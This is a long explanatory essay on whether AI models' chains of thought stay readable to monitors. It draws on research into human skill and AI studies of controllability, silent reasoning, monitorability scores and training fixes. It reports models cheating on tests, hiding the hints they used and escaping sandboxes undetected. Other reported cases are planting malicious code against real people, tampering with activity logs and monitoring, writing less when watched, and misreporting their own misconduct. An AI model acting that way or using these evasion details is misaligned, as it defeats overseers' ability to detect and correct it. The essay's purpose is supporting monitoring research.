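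Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control. The score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics.

Six months later the picture had changed. Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its safety tests, compares three of the company's models on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

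| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Comparing chains of similar length keeps a model from appearing to gain control just by writing less. But *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that Astra can fit more reasoning into the same number of tokens, so the comparison may understate its gain.

The odds of following the instruction rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra, so a change introduced in Astra can't explain the first increase.

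Tomek Korbak, who worked on both OpenAI studies, said that controllability had been increasing during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. So the effect of reinforcement learning seems to have reversed.

The two findings can be reconciled because the effects of reinforcement learning depend on what a model is trained to do. Olmo was trained on mathematics. Rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage a model to obey an instruction about lowercase letters while it reasons, so that ability can decay during training. Newer models also learn to use tools and to communicate with people and other AIs. Pachocki says that their reasoning has become mixed with these exchanges, many of which developers have to supervise. A model that learns to follow instructions in its messages may also start following them in its reasoning.

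Model-generated data could have a similar effect, because a model trained on many examples of other models' reasoning may learn to write a chain of thought in any style, as it can with other kinds of text. No one has directly tested either explanation yet, and the evidence that training on mathematics reduces control comes from one small model.

Being able to solve problems without written reasoning may also make it easier for a model to control what it writes in its reasoning. Korbak found that no-CoT capability and controllability were strongly correlated across a few generations of models. A model that can solve the genetics problem without writing out its reasoning can easily avoid the word "chromosome". This ability can't fully explain controllability, though, because reasoning in lowercase hardly interferes with solving a problem, and the models tested in March usually failed to follow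 that kind of instruction too.

Controllability also varies between companies. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Newer or more capable models therefore don't necessarily have more control, and what a company does to its models' reasoning during training probably matters.

Gaining controllability is closer to learning what to say than to practicing a skill until it becomes automatic. A golfer who stops attending to her grip doesn't become able to describe it in any style she is asked for. On the Olmo evidence, rewarding correct answers alone may even reduce controllability.

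### Recurrent depth and the dispute over Astra

An ordinary transformer runs each token through its stack of layers once. With *recurrent depth*, the design behind a *looped transformer*, some of those layers run several times before the model writes anything:

1. The first layers turn the text so far into lists of numbers, as usual.
2. A block of middle layers processes those numbers.
3. Instead of going on to the top of the stack, the result returns to the bottom of the same block, which processes it again.
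4. After a set number of rounds, or when some rule says to stop, the last layers produce the next token.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 three times. Each token then passes through 20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 layers, although the model stores only 60. To multiply 47 × 36, such a model might work out 282 in the first round, 1410 in the second and their sum in the third, then write 1692. The intermediate results would be numbers inside the network, which people can't read the way they read a chain of thought.

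Safety researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does in its internal states instead of in language. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that neuralese appeals to developers because they can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

At the start of September 2026, the news site *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Its anonymous source said the technique improved the model's performance but would make less of the thinking visible in models like it. The site added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

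Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He thought that Astra's recurrence was probably limited and that the model still relied on its chain of thought, though less than before. He mainly feared that developers would add more and more loops until models did almost all of their reasoning internally. Investigators had recently used chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face's systems, and he said that internal reasoning would have greatly undermined that work.

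A commenter called xuan was less alarmed, arguing that a few loops do roughly what extra layers would do. Xuan said that about 100 forward passes' worth of computation per token would be more worrying. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported the experts' concern and OpenAI's assurance that it was committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable.

About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

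The reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but then said the increase in depth seemed minor. Others objected to any step in this direction, because one company's restraint might not last and its competitors might not copy it. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to Pachocki's post.

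Pachocki's figure is good evidence that Astra can't reason silently indefinitely. GPT-4 could do little in one forward pass, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of a long calculation. But the figure compares Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and not with its predecessor Sol, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Doubling the depth may also make a large difference. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs about the cup puzzles, a model with two and a half times as many layers could handle lists thousands of times as long.

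Korbak attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions this because the drop is larger than earlier trends would predict, and it calls the unexplained part "dark matter". The November study confirms that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether architecture explains the drop, because a small amount of recurrence might contribute little.

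OpenAI could test this by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing their no-CoT capability. If the looped model did much better at the same perplexity, architecture would be a good explanation for Astra's distance from the line. If the two did equally well, that distance must have another cause, such as contamination or later training.

### Pretraining as the closer counterpart of practice

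Pachocki gave his own account a few days later in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that monitorability had declined partly because models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and partly because improved pretraining had made them "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

If he is right, the learner driver's year on the road is more like pretraining than reinforcement learning, because pretraining supplies the repetition. A base model is trained on common sums and standard chess openings many times, usually without the steps behind them, and it has to predict each token in one forward pass. It could memorize common answers, as Logan's participants did. It could also learn more general shortcuts, like Anderson's compiled rules.

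However, the order differs from the one in Anderson's theory, because a language model acquires a great deal of silent skill before it learns to write out long reasoning. Pachocki describes training for reasoning as having unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. The German second-graders are a better match for language models because they used their shortcut before they could report it.

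On this view, a newer model may write fewer steps than an older one because it could already do more silently when reinforcement learning began, rather than because training removed those steps. Someone who compared only the finished models could easily and mistakenly attribute the difference to the reward for correct answers. The reward may still teach the model something that pretraining does not, namely when it can safely skip writing steps.

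To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers could take several versions of one base model, saved at different points in its pretraining. Perplexity would differ between the versions, while the architecture would stay the same. They would make two copies of each version and train both on the same questions, letting them write as much as they liked. One copy would earn a reward for each correct answer. The other would receive equally many rewards, handed out at random. Neither would have a length penalty or learn from other models' text. Before and after, both would answer newly written problems without a chain of thought:

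effect of the reward = gain with real rewards − gain with random rewards

Suppose a model's accuracy without written reasoning rises from 20% to 32% with real rewards and from 20% to 25% with random ones. Rewarding correct answers then accounts for 7 of the 12 points, and the other 5 come from repetition or from habits that the updates happened to strengthen. Researchers could compare those 7 points with the gain from using the same amount of compute for more pretraining.

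They should also include kinds of problems that neither copy practiced, to show whether any gain in silent reasoning is general or tied to what was practiced, as Logan's instances are.

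## What the comparison predicts for monitors, and what monitoring tests show

A monitor that reads a chain of thought is in much the same position as the psychologists who asked golfers, surgeons and children how they did things. If training affects models as practice affects people, we should expect the following:

- Routine work goes quiet first, and unfamiliar work brings the words back. Experienced golfers forgot their ordinary putts but remembered the ones they made with a strange putter.
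- Behavior changes before the account of it does. The German second-graders used their shortcut for a while before they reported it.
- A model asked afterwards how it got an answer describes a textbook method that it didn't use. People who can't observe the causes of their judgments tend to offer common beliefs about such judgments instead.
- Intentions stay in the text after the mechanics have dropped out. Skilled golfers talked about distance and line while they putted, but said little about their grip and swing.

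Overseers most need to see a model's intentions. They can do without seeing how it multiplies if it still writes down that it plans to cheat.

### How researchers score monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of monitorability, of three kinds.

*Intervention* evaluations change one thing about the task and test whether a monitor can tell why the model's behavior changed. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question but switches to C when the question includes a hint that the answer is C. The monitor has to find evidence in the chain of thought that the hint caused the switch.

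*Process* evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model used.

In *outcome-property* evaluations, the monitor uses the model's reasoning or actions to predict something researchers can check in the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

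One score OpenAI uses, called g-mean², is

score = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, since its specificity is 0. A monitor that flags at random can score at most 0.25, which it does by flagging half of all cases.

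In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Extra thinking time also helped the monitors more when they could read the chain of thought. The clearest failure was very low monitorability on Scruples, a set of everyday moral disputes that OpenAI used to test for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A wish to please may work like the shoppers' preference for stockings on the right, which influenced their choice without being one of their reasons.

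### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. One would expect this if models do real reasoning in their chain of thought, although a longer text also gives a monitor more chances to find something.

Monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. If rewarding answers steadily compiled away readable reasoning, monitorability should have fallen. OpenAI cautioned that much larger runs might still reduce it.

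Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A small model that thought for a long time could roughly match a large model that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model requires extra computation and slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. This fits the idea that pretraining affects models the way practice affects people, because a larger model can do more of the work inside each forward pass. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend.

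In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Shorter output therefore can't explain the whole decline. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of more reinforcement learning.

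### Whether the account catches up with the behavior

In Siegler and Stern's study, the children's reports soon caught up with what they were doing.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether training would similarly make a model's account of its reasoning more accurate. Its researchers put hints in questions and checked whether Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hints it used. They gave Claude outcome-based training on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that practice on complex tasks would make it rely more on its written reasoning and so mention the hints more often.

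Claude's disclosure of the hints it used at first rose as expected, by 63% of its starting level on one evaluation and by 41% on another. It then leveled off, and even with much more training it never passed 28% on the first evaluation or 20% on the second, so Claude still did not disclose most of the hints it used. If the early gains ended at those ceilings, disclosure had started at about 17% and 14%.

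The children had an advantage because their shortcut was the solution to the problem, so they were likely to notice it as they worked. Claude was rewarded for its answers and not for mentioning hints, so any improvement in disclosure was a side effect.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that the size of that side effect depends on the training data. They used outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning to train two small open models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, that had already learned to write long chains of thought. The reward covered only correctness and format. They trained separate copies on mathematics, code, science or *instruction following* (in which a program checks whether a response obeys stated constraints), and other copies on mixtures.

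The researchers measured monitorability mainly with hints, using the same score as OpenAI. These are the average gains for the two models on tests of science, code and general knowledge:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
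| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early rise and later stall resemble what happened to Claude. Some of the contrast may come from how Xiong and colleagues calculated it. The early figure is the best score in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually look like a gain even if nothing has changed. The later figure starts from that peak, which makes further improvement harder to show.

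The effect on monitorability depended on the kind of training data. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science made it much less monitorable on code and on a test of whether it would hide its abilities. But training on instruction following helped even when it came late. Models that trained for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then 600 on instruction following peaked at 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for models that trained only on the other three. The late group trained for longer overall, but extra steps on the other data had led to little improvement.

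Xiong and colleagues found that training on hard problems made the smaller model's reasoning less monitorable, although Anthropic had hoped that complex training tasks would help. The model's average monitorability was 0.39 after training on mathematics problems that it mostly solved already, and 0.21 after training on problems that it mostly got wrong. The researchers suspect that a model that rarely finds the right answer gets too little reward to develop consistent ways of reasoning.

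Monitorability doesn't seem to have risen because the models came to depend more on their written steps. The gains coincided with less varied responses and more attention to the question, and models that scored higher tended to pay less attention to their reasoning when they wrote the answer. Attention is only a rough guide to influence. Still, Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", because a model that attends closely to the question may mention a hint in it even if its reasoning doesn't drive its answer.

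They checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of a reasoning chain and seeing whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed well with the hint scores on most tasks for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

So far, outcome-only training seems to narrow the gap between what a model does and what it writes at first, but then to leave most of it open. This pattern doesn't match the children's well. Neither study recorded when a model began to use a particular shortcut and when it first mentioned it, so whether behavior changes first is untested. Someone could test this by saving a model every few steps while it learns a known shortcut. In Google's small training run, the gap widened as hacking rose and mentions of it fell, but that training put pressure on the thoughts themselves.

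### Hard questions with easy cheats

Some evidence supports the prediction that models stop writing out their reasoning on routine work first. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 had often settled on its answer before it started writing, but it wrote out reasoning anyway. Newer models can skip the writing as well. Claude Opus 4.7 uses *adaptive reasoning*, which means it decides for each action how much to write, if anything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that when this model cheated on cybersecurity tasks, it rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. Monitors therefore have the least to read when a model treats an action as not worth thinking about, and a model may treat a forbidden action that way.

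Xiong and colleagues found that models became less monitorable as logic puzzles grew larger, and were less monitorable on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. We might expect the opposite if unfamiliar work made models write out their reasoning again. The researchers suggest that a model can write out a full solution to an easy question, but may use the hint on a hard one without saying so.

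This doesn't contradict the argument that hard tasks force a model to show its working, because a hard question can still be easy to cheat on. A large logic puzzle takes many steps to solve, but a model can copy the answer from a hint in one step, whatever the puzzle's size, and it has more to gain from copying when the puzzle is harder.

Monitors do better when the misbehavior itself takes a lot of reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to solve extra mathematics problems without alerting a monitor. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read everything and knew to look for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra could hide its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

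OpenAI found that finished models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, but Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer responses during training made their smaller model harder to monitor. Average scores fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the looser limit taught the model to ramble.

None of this tests novelty itself, because a puzzle's difficulty doesn't show whether it is new to the model. The golfers' strange putter changed the feel of the stroke but left the task the same. An equivalent test for a model would present a practiced kind of problem in an unfamiliar notation, with the same number of steps. If the model wrote out more of its steps and a monitor caught more of its cheating, novelty would be helping in the way the human studies suggest. Until someone runs this test, the evidence shows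 only that difficulty is not a substitute for novelty.

### What a model says when someone asks

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked to add 36 and 59 without writing anything first. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that the network reaches this answer by two parallel routes. One estimates the total at around 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95.

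When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it said it had used the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The tracing found no sign of this method. Because the tracing used a simplified stand-in for the network, it may have missed something, but the two routes it found do explain the answer.

This is almost exactly what we would expect from the human studies. But practice may not be the cause. Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, and it learned to add by predicting correct totals. It may never have used the carrying method without writing out the steps, in which case its explanation of how it adds was never accurate to begin with.

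The example also involves no chain of thought. A model that has written out its working can look back at it, which a surgeon describing yesterday's operation can't do. OpenAI used this by asking models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with the original reasoning still in view. This made the models easier to monitor, especially if they had thought only briefly at first. Repeating the question helped further.

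But most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought that a model wrote before it replied. Monitors that saw only the reply improved less. OpenAI concludes that models' replies to users reveal little, while their reasoning reveals more. Ericsson and Simon similarly distinguished between people thinking aloud and people explaining themselves to someone else.

Models' replies are least dependable when they are asked about their own misconduct, which is where overseers would most like to use them. In the cybersecurity tests, AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or against the rules. The models didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have really misunderstood the rules. A model that thinks a forbidden action is allowed gives a false account of the rules, which is a different fault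 from reciting a method it didn't use.

The prediction about textbook methods therefore holds in the case researchers have traced most closely. They don't know how often it holds, because checking requires an independent record of what the network did, which they can rarely get for anything longer than a small sum.

### Whether intentions stay in the text

In 2025, models often wrote openly that they were going to hack. That fits the idea that models still put their plans into words after they stop spelling out routine steps, but newer evidence supports this idea less well.

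Every model in AISI's analysis of cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, including by searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task. Often the models did not reason about the cheating in their chains of thought. Some reasoned about whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway.

Golfers keep talking about strategy because it needs their attention. A model's decision to look up the answer may need hardly any attention, even though it is the kind of intention that matters to an overseer. It can be as small a step as carrying a 1 when adding.

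Stated intentions can also mislead. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by planting malicious code in software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

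A monitor reading that chain of thought would have seen the attack coming but found a poor explanation for it. The model's reasoning resembles the reasons the shoppers gave for choosing their stockings, except that the model's excuse may have helped cause the attack. If Mythos 5 would attack its targets only if it believed they were simulated, the bad argument was part of the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behavior as evidence of misalignment even when the model states a belief that it is in a simulation.

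### The UK AI Security Institute's December report

In May 2026, AISI forecast that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode. In its tests of new models, it then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on December 2, reports that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

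According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. An independent estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, ranges from 8 minutes to an hour on a broader set of tasks, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

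AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. The test measures how well models can omit content when told to, and the report has no figures for how often they do so unprompted.

Another experiment tested the alternative to reading a model's reasoning, which is to monitor only its actions. Models tried to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, but the model still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, which AISI calls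 DERWENT without naming its developer, succeeded in 32% of its attempts.

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitors that read chains of thought also do best when the misbehavior takes many steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful for such cases. AISI saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

Reading the reasoning has also continued to work in some serious cases. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work, as 凤凰网 reports. But their reasoning stayed transparent and their intentions were readable in it, as the comparison with golfers would suggest. The evaluation group METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

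Other findings have no counterpart in the studies of practice. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Familiarity with the task can't explain a reduction caused by being watched.

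## Ways to keep or recover readable reasoning

Surgeons who leave out most of their decisions when teaching can describe many of them once an interviewer asks the right questions. Developers may likewise be able to recover reasoning that a model has stopped writing down, or keep the model from dropping it. But a false explanation can satisfy readers, so a model that seems to explain itself better after training may only have become more convincing.

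### Questioning the expert

*Cognitive task analysis* is a set of interview methods for drawing out what experts know about a task but don't think to mention. The military developed it, and Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed how well it works for training surgeons. An analyst typically proceeds like this:

1. She watches experts at work and reads existing descriptions, so that she has a rough list of steps before the first interview.
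2. She interviews several experts. She takes each one through the procedure in order and asks at every step what he looks for, what could go wrong, which alternatives he has and how he chooses between them.
3. She merges the answers into one document and sends it back to the experts, often more than once, until they agree on it.
4. She checks the document against performance, for instance by comparing it with a recording of the operation.

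The questions matter more than the interviewer's patience. A surgeon asked "How do you do a colonoscopy?" may answer "advance the scope". The question "How do you know when to stop pushing?" is about a decision the surgeon might otherwise never mention.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compared the two kinds of question. Nine trauma surgeons described an emergency procedure on their own, five of them with instruments and visual aids in front of them. A tenth, chosen at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. His account was more complete and accurate than those of the other nine, who missed nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so some of the advantage may have come from him rather than from the method.

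Trials with learners are better evidence. Edwards and colleagues found 12 studies, ten of them randomized, with 327 participants in total. Surgical trainees who learned from a cognitive task analysis outscored conventionally taught trainees by 1.36 standard deviations on knowledge of the procedure and by 2.06 on technique. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught from a task analysis scored higher on knowledge than about 91% of the conventionally taught trainees.

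Effects that large may be overstated, because the trials were small and some had weak comparison groups. In a trial on knee surgery, the comparison group got no additional learning materials, according to *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery*, so that trial can't separate the benefit of the method from that of extra study. The advantage could also come from better-organized lessons. Feldon and Stowe checked this in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* by analyzing the content of lessons from an experiment. The interviews had produced more specific information, which explained more of the advantage than the design of the lessons did.

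Medical students benefited less. In the two trials that tested technique in students only, those taught using cognitive task analysis did no better than those taught conventionally. Edwards and colleagues suggest that beginners need some surgical experience before they can use this kind of detail. On a written test about hand surgery, however, 100 students averaged 89% after using an app based on cognitive task analysis and 76% after a video lecture. As in the imaginary sugar factory, instruction can improve people's answers about a task without improving their performance.

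Cognitive task analysis recovers steps that experts leave unsaid, but it takes many hours of their time. When learners succeed with the resulting instructions, that shows the instructions work, but not that any surgeon follows them. The instructions combine several people's answers, and experts who are questioned may give a sensible reason that never guided what they did.

### Rewarding chains that predict the output

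A developer can change how a model thinks, which nobody can do to a surgeon. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model for writing chains of thought that reveal what it is about to do. They measure this with *mutual information*, the amount that reading the chain reduces one's uncertainty about the output. Like Yu and colleagues' bonus for causal importance, this method rewards the link between chain and output, but it needs no reward for correct answers.

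The model writes several responses to the same question. For each output, the training program computes how probable the model finds it after its own chain, and how probable on average after all the chains in the group:

reward = (1 / output length) × log [p(output | question, own chain) / average of p(output | question, each chain)]

Suppose a model writes four programs for a coding task, and one of them cheats by returning the values the tests expect. If the chain that led to that program describes the trick, the model might give the program a probability of 8% after this chain and 1% after each of the other three. The average of the four probabilities is 2.75%, and 8% is 2.9 times that average. The reward is the natural logarithm of this ratio, 1.07, divided by the program's length. If the chain gives no sign of the trick, the program is about equally probable after all four chains and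 the reward is close to zero.

Nobody has to label the cheating, and no monitor reads the chain, so the model has no particular monitor to fool. Anwar and colleagues also cap the reward for the clearest chains, so that training works mainly on the least informative ones, and limit how far the model may change the outputs that follow a given chain. Without this limit, the model could earn the reward with a private code, such as writing "blue" before every program that cheats.

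They tried the method on three models whose reasoning other training had already damaged. The first had gone through training with a length penalty. The second, a small coding model, had learned to pass the visible tests while evading a monitor that read its chains. The third answered customers' questions about a fictional company's products. It had trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal defects and then described a monitor that looked for concealment. The results for the last two were:

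| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Programs that are correct | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Defects that the support model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor flags | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Denials that it missed fell from about 34% of the cases with a defect to 2%. But the monitor missed most of the cheating that remained in the coding task.

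Much of the improvement came from better behavior. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revelation*, in which the model does the same thing but writes it down, from *replacement*, in which it switches to different reasoning and a different output. To tell which had happened, they gave the repaired model's chains to the original, cheating model. With those chains, the original model wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the repaired model did. So a given chain still led to the same kind of program, but the repaired model wrote different chains. The researchers suspect that clear chains leading to correct code were easier for the model to produce than clear chains leading to a cheat. A model that is already good at cheating openly might instead learn to write clear chains that lead to cheats.

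Without the limit on private codes, the monitor flagged more of the cheating programs (54.5%), but it also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the others, compared with 3.9% under the full method. Only 20.7% of programs were correct, because many of the cheating programs had become ordinary failures.

The repair lengthened the chains of thought of the model trained with a length penalty. On graduate-level science questions, the penalty had cut the median chain from 681 tokens to 230, and the repair brought it back up to 311. Accuracy rose slightly, from 44.3% to 46.6%, compared with 50.4% before the penalty. Another model graded how completely and clearly each chain explained the answer. By this measure, the repair undid 56% of the damage on science questions but only 24% on competition mathematics. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with an appendix, which gives the repaired model a lower average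 grade on the science questions (3.465 out of 4) than the main text gives the damaged one (3.480). The repair did not make the model noticeably better at shaping its chain of thought when instructed to.

The method is meant to reduce idle and unreadable steps, but it gives no reward when the model's answer no longer depends on what it has written, which is where compilation should appear first. If a model answers 1692 whatever it has written about 47 × 36, the ratio in the formula is always 1 and the reward is zero. There is also little direct evidence that the method makes idle steps affect the answer again. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that shifted the probability of the model's final answer by at least 10 percentage points. After the repair, 42% of the damaged model's chains contained such a passage, up from 37%, and the margins of error overlap heavily.

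Even a chain that predicts the output well may not help a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, split the information in a chain into two parts:

information about the output = information about the property + information about the rest of the output

The property is whatever the monitor looks for, such as cheating. A chain could include every variable name in a program without revealing whether the program cheats. In the extreme case, the model could copy its whole output into the chain, which would score very well but explain nothing. The researchers did not see this happen, and they think models' tendency to reason step by step makes it less likely. The method therefore makes a chain more useful for predicting what the model will do, but does not guarantee that the chain accurately explains why.

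### Rewarding a model for naming its influences

Claude often used hints without mentioning them. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to admit such influences. They wrote pairs of tasks that were identical except that one contained something meant to sway the model, such as a suggested answer or a reason to deceive a customer. One judge looked only at the answer and decided whether the model had given the response that the influence pointed to. Another looked only at the chain and decided whether it gave the influence as a reason for that response. In the reinforcement learning version, the rewards were:

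| | Chain credits the influence | Chain does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the influence | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not follow it | −2 | 0 |

The two other versions trained the model on text. A copy of the model with extra instructions showed it how to explain its use of the influence or its reasons for setting the influence aside. In one version, the model imitated finished examples. In the other, it wrote its own responses and the copy scored each word of the reasoning.

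Fu and colleagues tested three models with three monitors, and their main score rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor. On a scale of 0 to 100, one combination gained 30.5 points and another only 0.01. The monitors were different models from the judge used in training, so the gains don't come only from learning to satisfy that judge.

The reward table has an awkward consequence. A model that resists the influence and doesn't mention it earns nothing, while one that gives in and says so earns 4. Suppose a model gives in a fraction q of the time and admits it in a fraction d of those cases. Leaving aside the rarer case where it announces that it will give in and then doesn't, its average reward is

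q × [4d − 2(1 − d)] = q(6d − 2)

Once the model admits the influence more than a third of the time, it can get more reward by giving in to it more often. The reward therefore encourages open misbehavior, which is easier to monitor but still harmful. The other two versions don't create this incentive.

One published example shows that a model can become more honest toward a monitor without becoming more honest toward users. The model had to promote an app that claimed to protect privacy while collecting its users' data, and was told that downloads might suffer if it didn't stress privacy. In one chain before training, the model wrote that it refused to deceive anyone, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After training, the advertisement was just as misleading, but the model wrote plainly in its chains that it was stressing privacy for the sake of downloads. Each of the three monitors judged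 each chain four times. They flagged the new chains every time, but none had flagged the original chain more than once.

Disclosure can also be false. If a model would have answered C without any hint, it still earns 4 points for crediting the hint. Fu and colleagues worked out how much this uncertainty matters. Let p₁ be how often the model gives the suggested answer with the hint and p₀ how often it does so without. At least a share R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ of the suggested answers must be due to the hint. If the monitor flags a share s of all the suggested answers, the share it catches of those that the hint really caused lies between

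max(0, (s + R − 1) / R) and min(1, s / R)

Suppose the model answers C 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, and the monitor flags 60% of the C answers given with the hint. R is then 0.5, and the monitor could be catching anywhere from 20% to 100% of the answers caused by the hint. The sensitivity that OpenAI uses in its tests with hints is the upper limit of this range. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, scores based on the lower limit also rose in 26 of the 27 combinations, so the gains don't depend on using the upper limit. But they acknowledge that neither score establishes that the reasoning has become more faithful.

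This training gets the model to mention outside influences that it had been leaving out of its written reasoning. It doesn't teach the model to write out the steps of a calculation. A developer who uses it also needs a separate test of honesty, because the model has now been trained on this one.

### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Before long chains of thought became standard, OpenAI tried to make models' solutions easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues trained a strong model, the *prover*, to write solutions to grade-school math problems for a much weaker model, the *verifier*. The prover earned reward for solutions the verifier accepted, but they had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution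 and became harder to fool, and the process repeated.

Over several rounds, people became better at judging whether the helpful prover's solutions were right, even with little time to read them. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging the solutions as before. But the most legible prover's accuracy had improved only about half as much as that of a prover trained for correctness alone.

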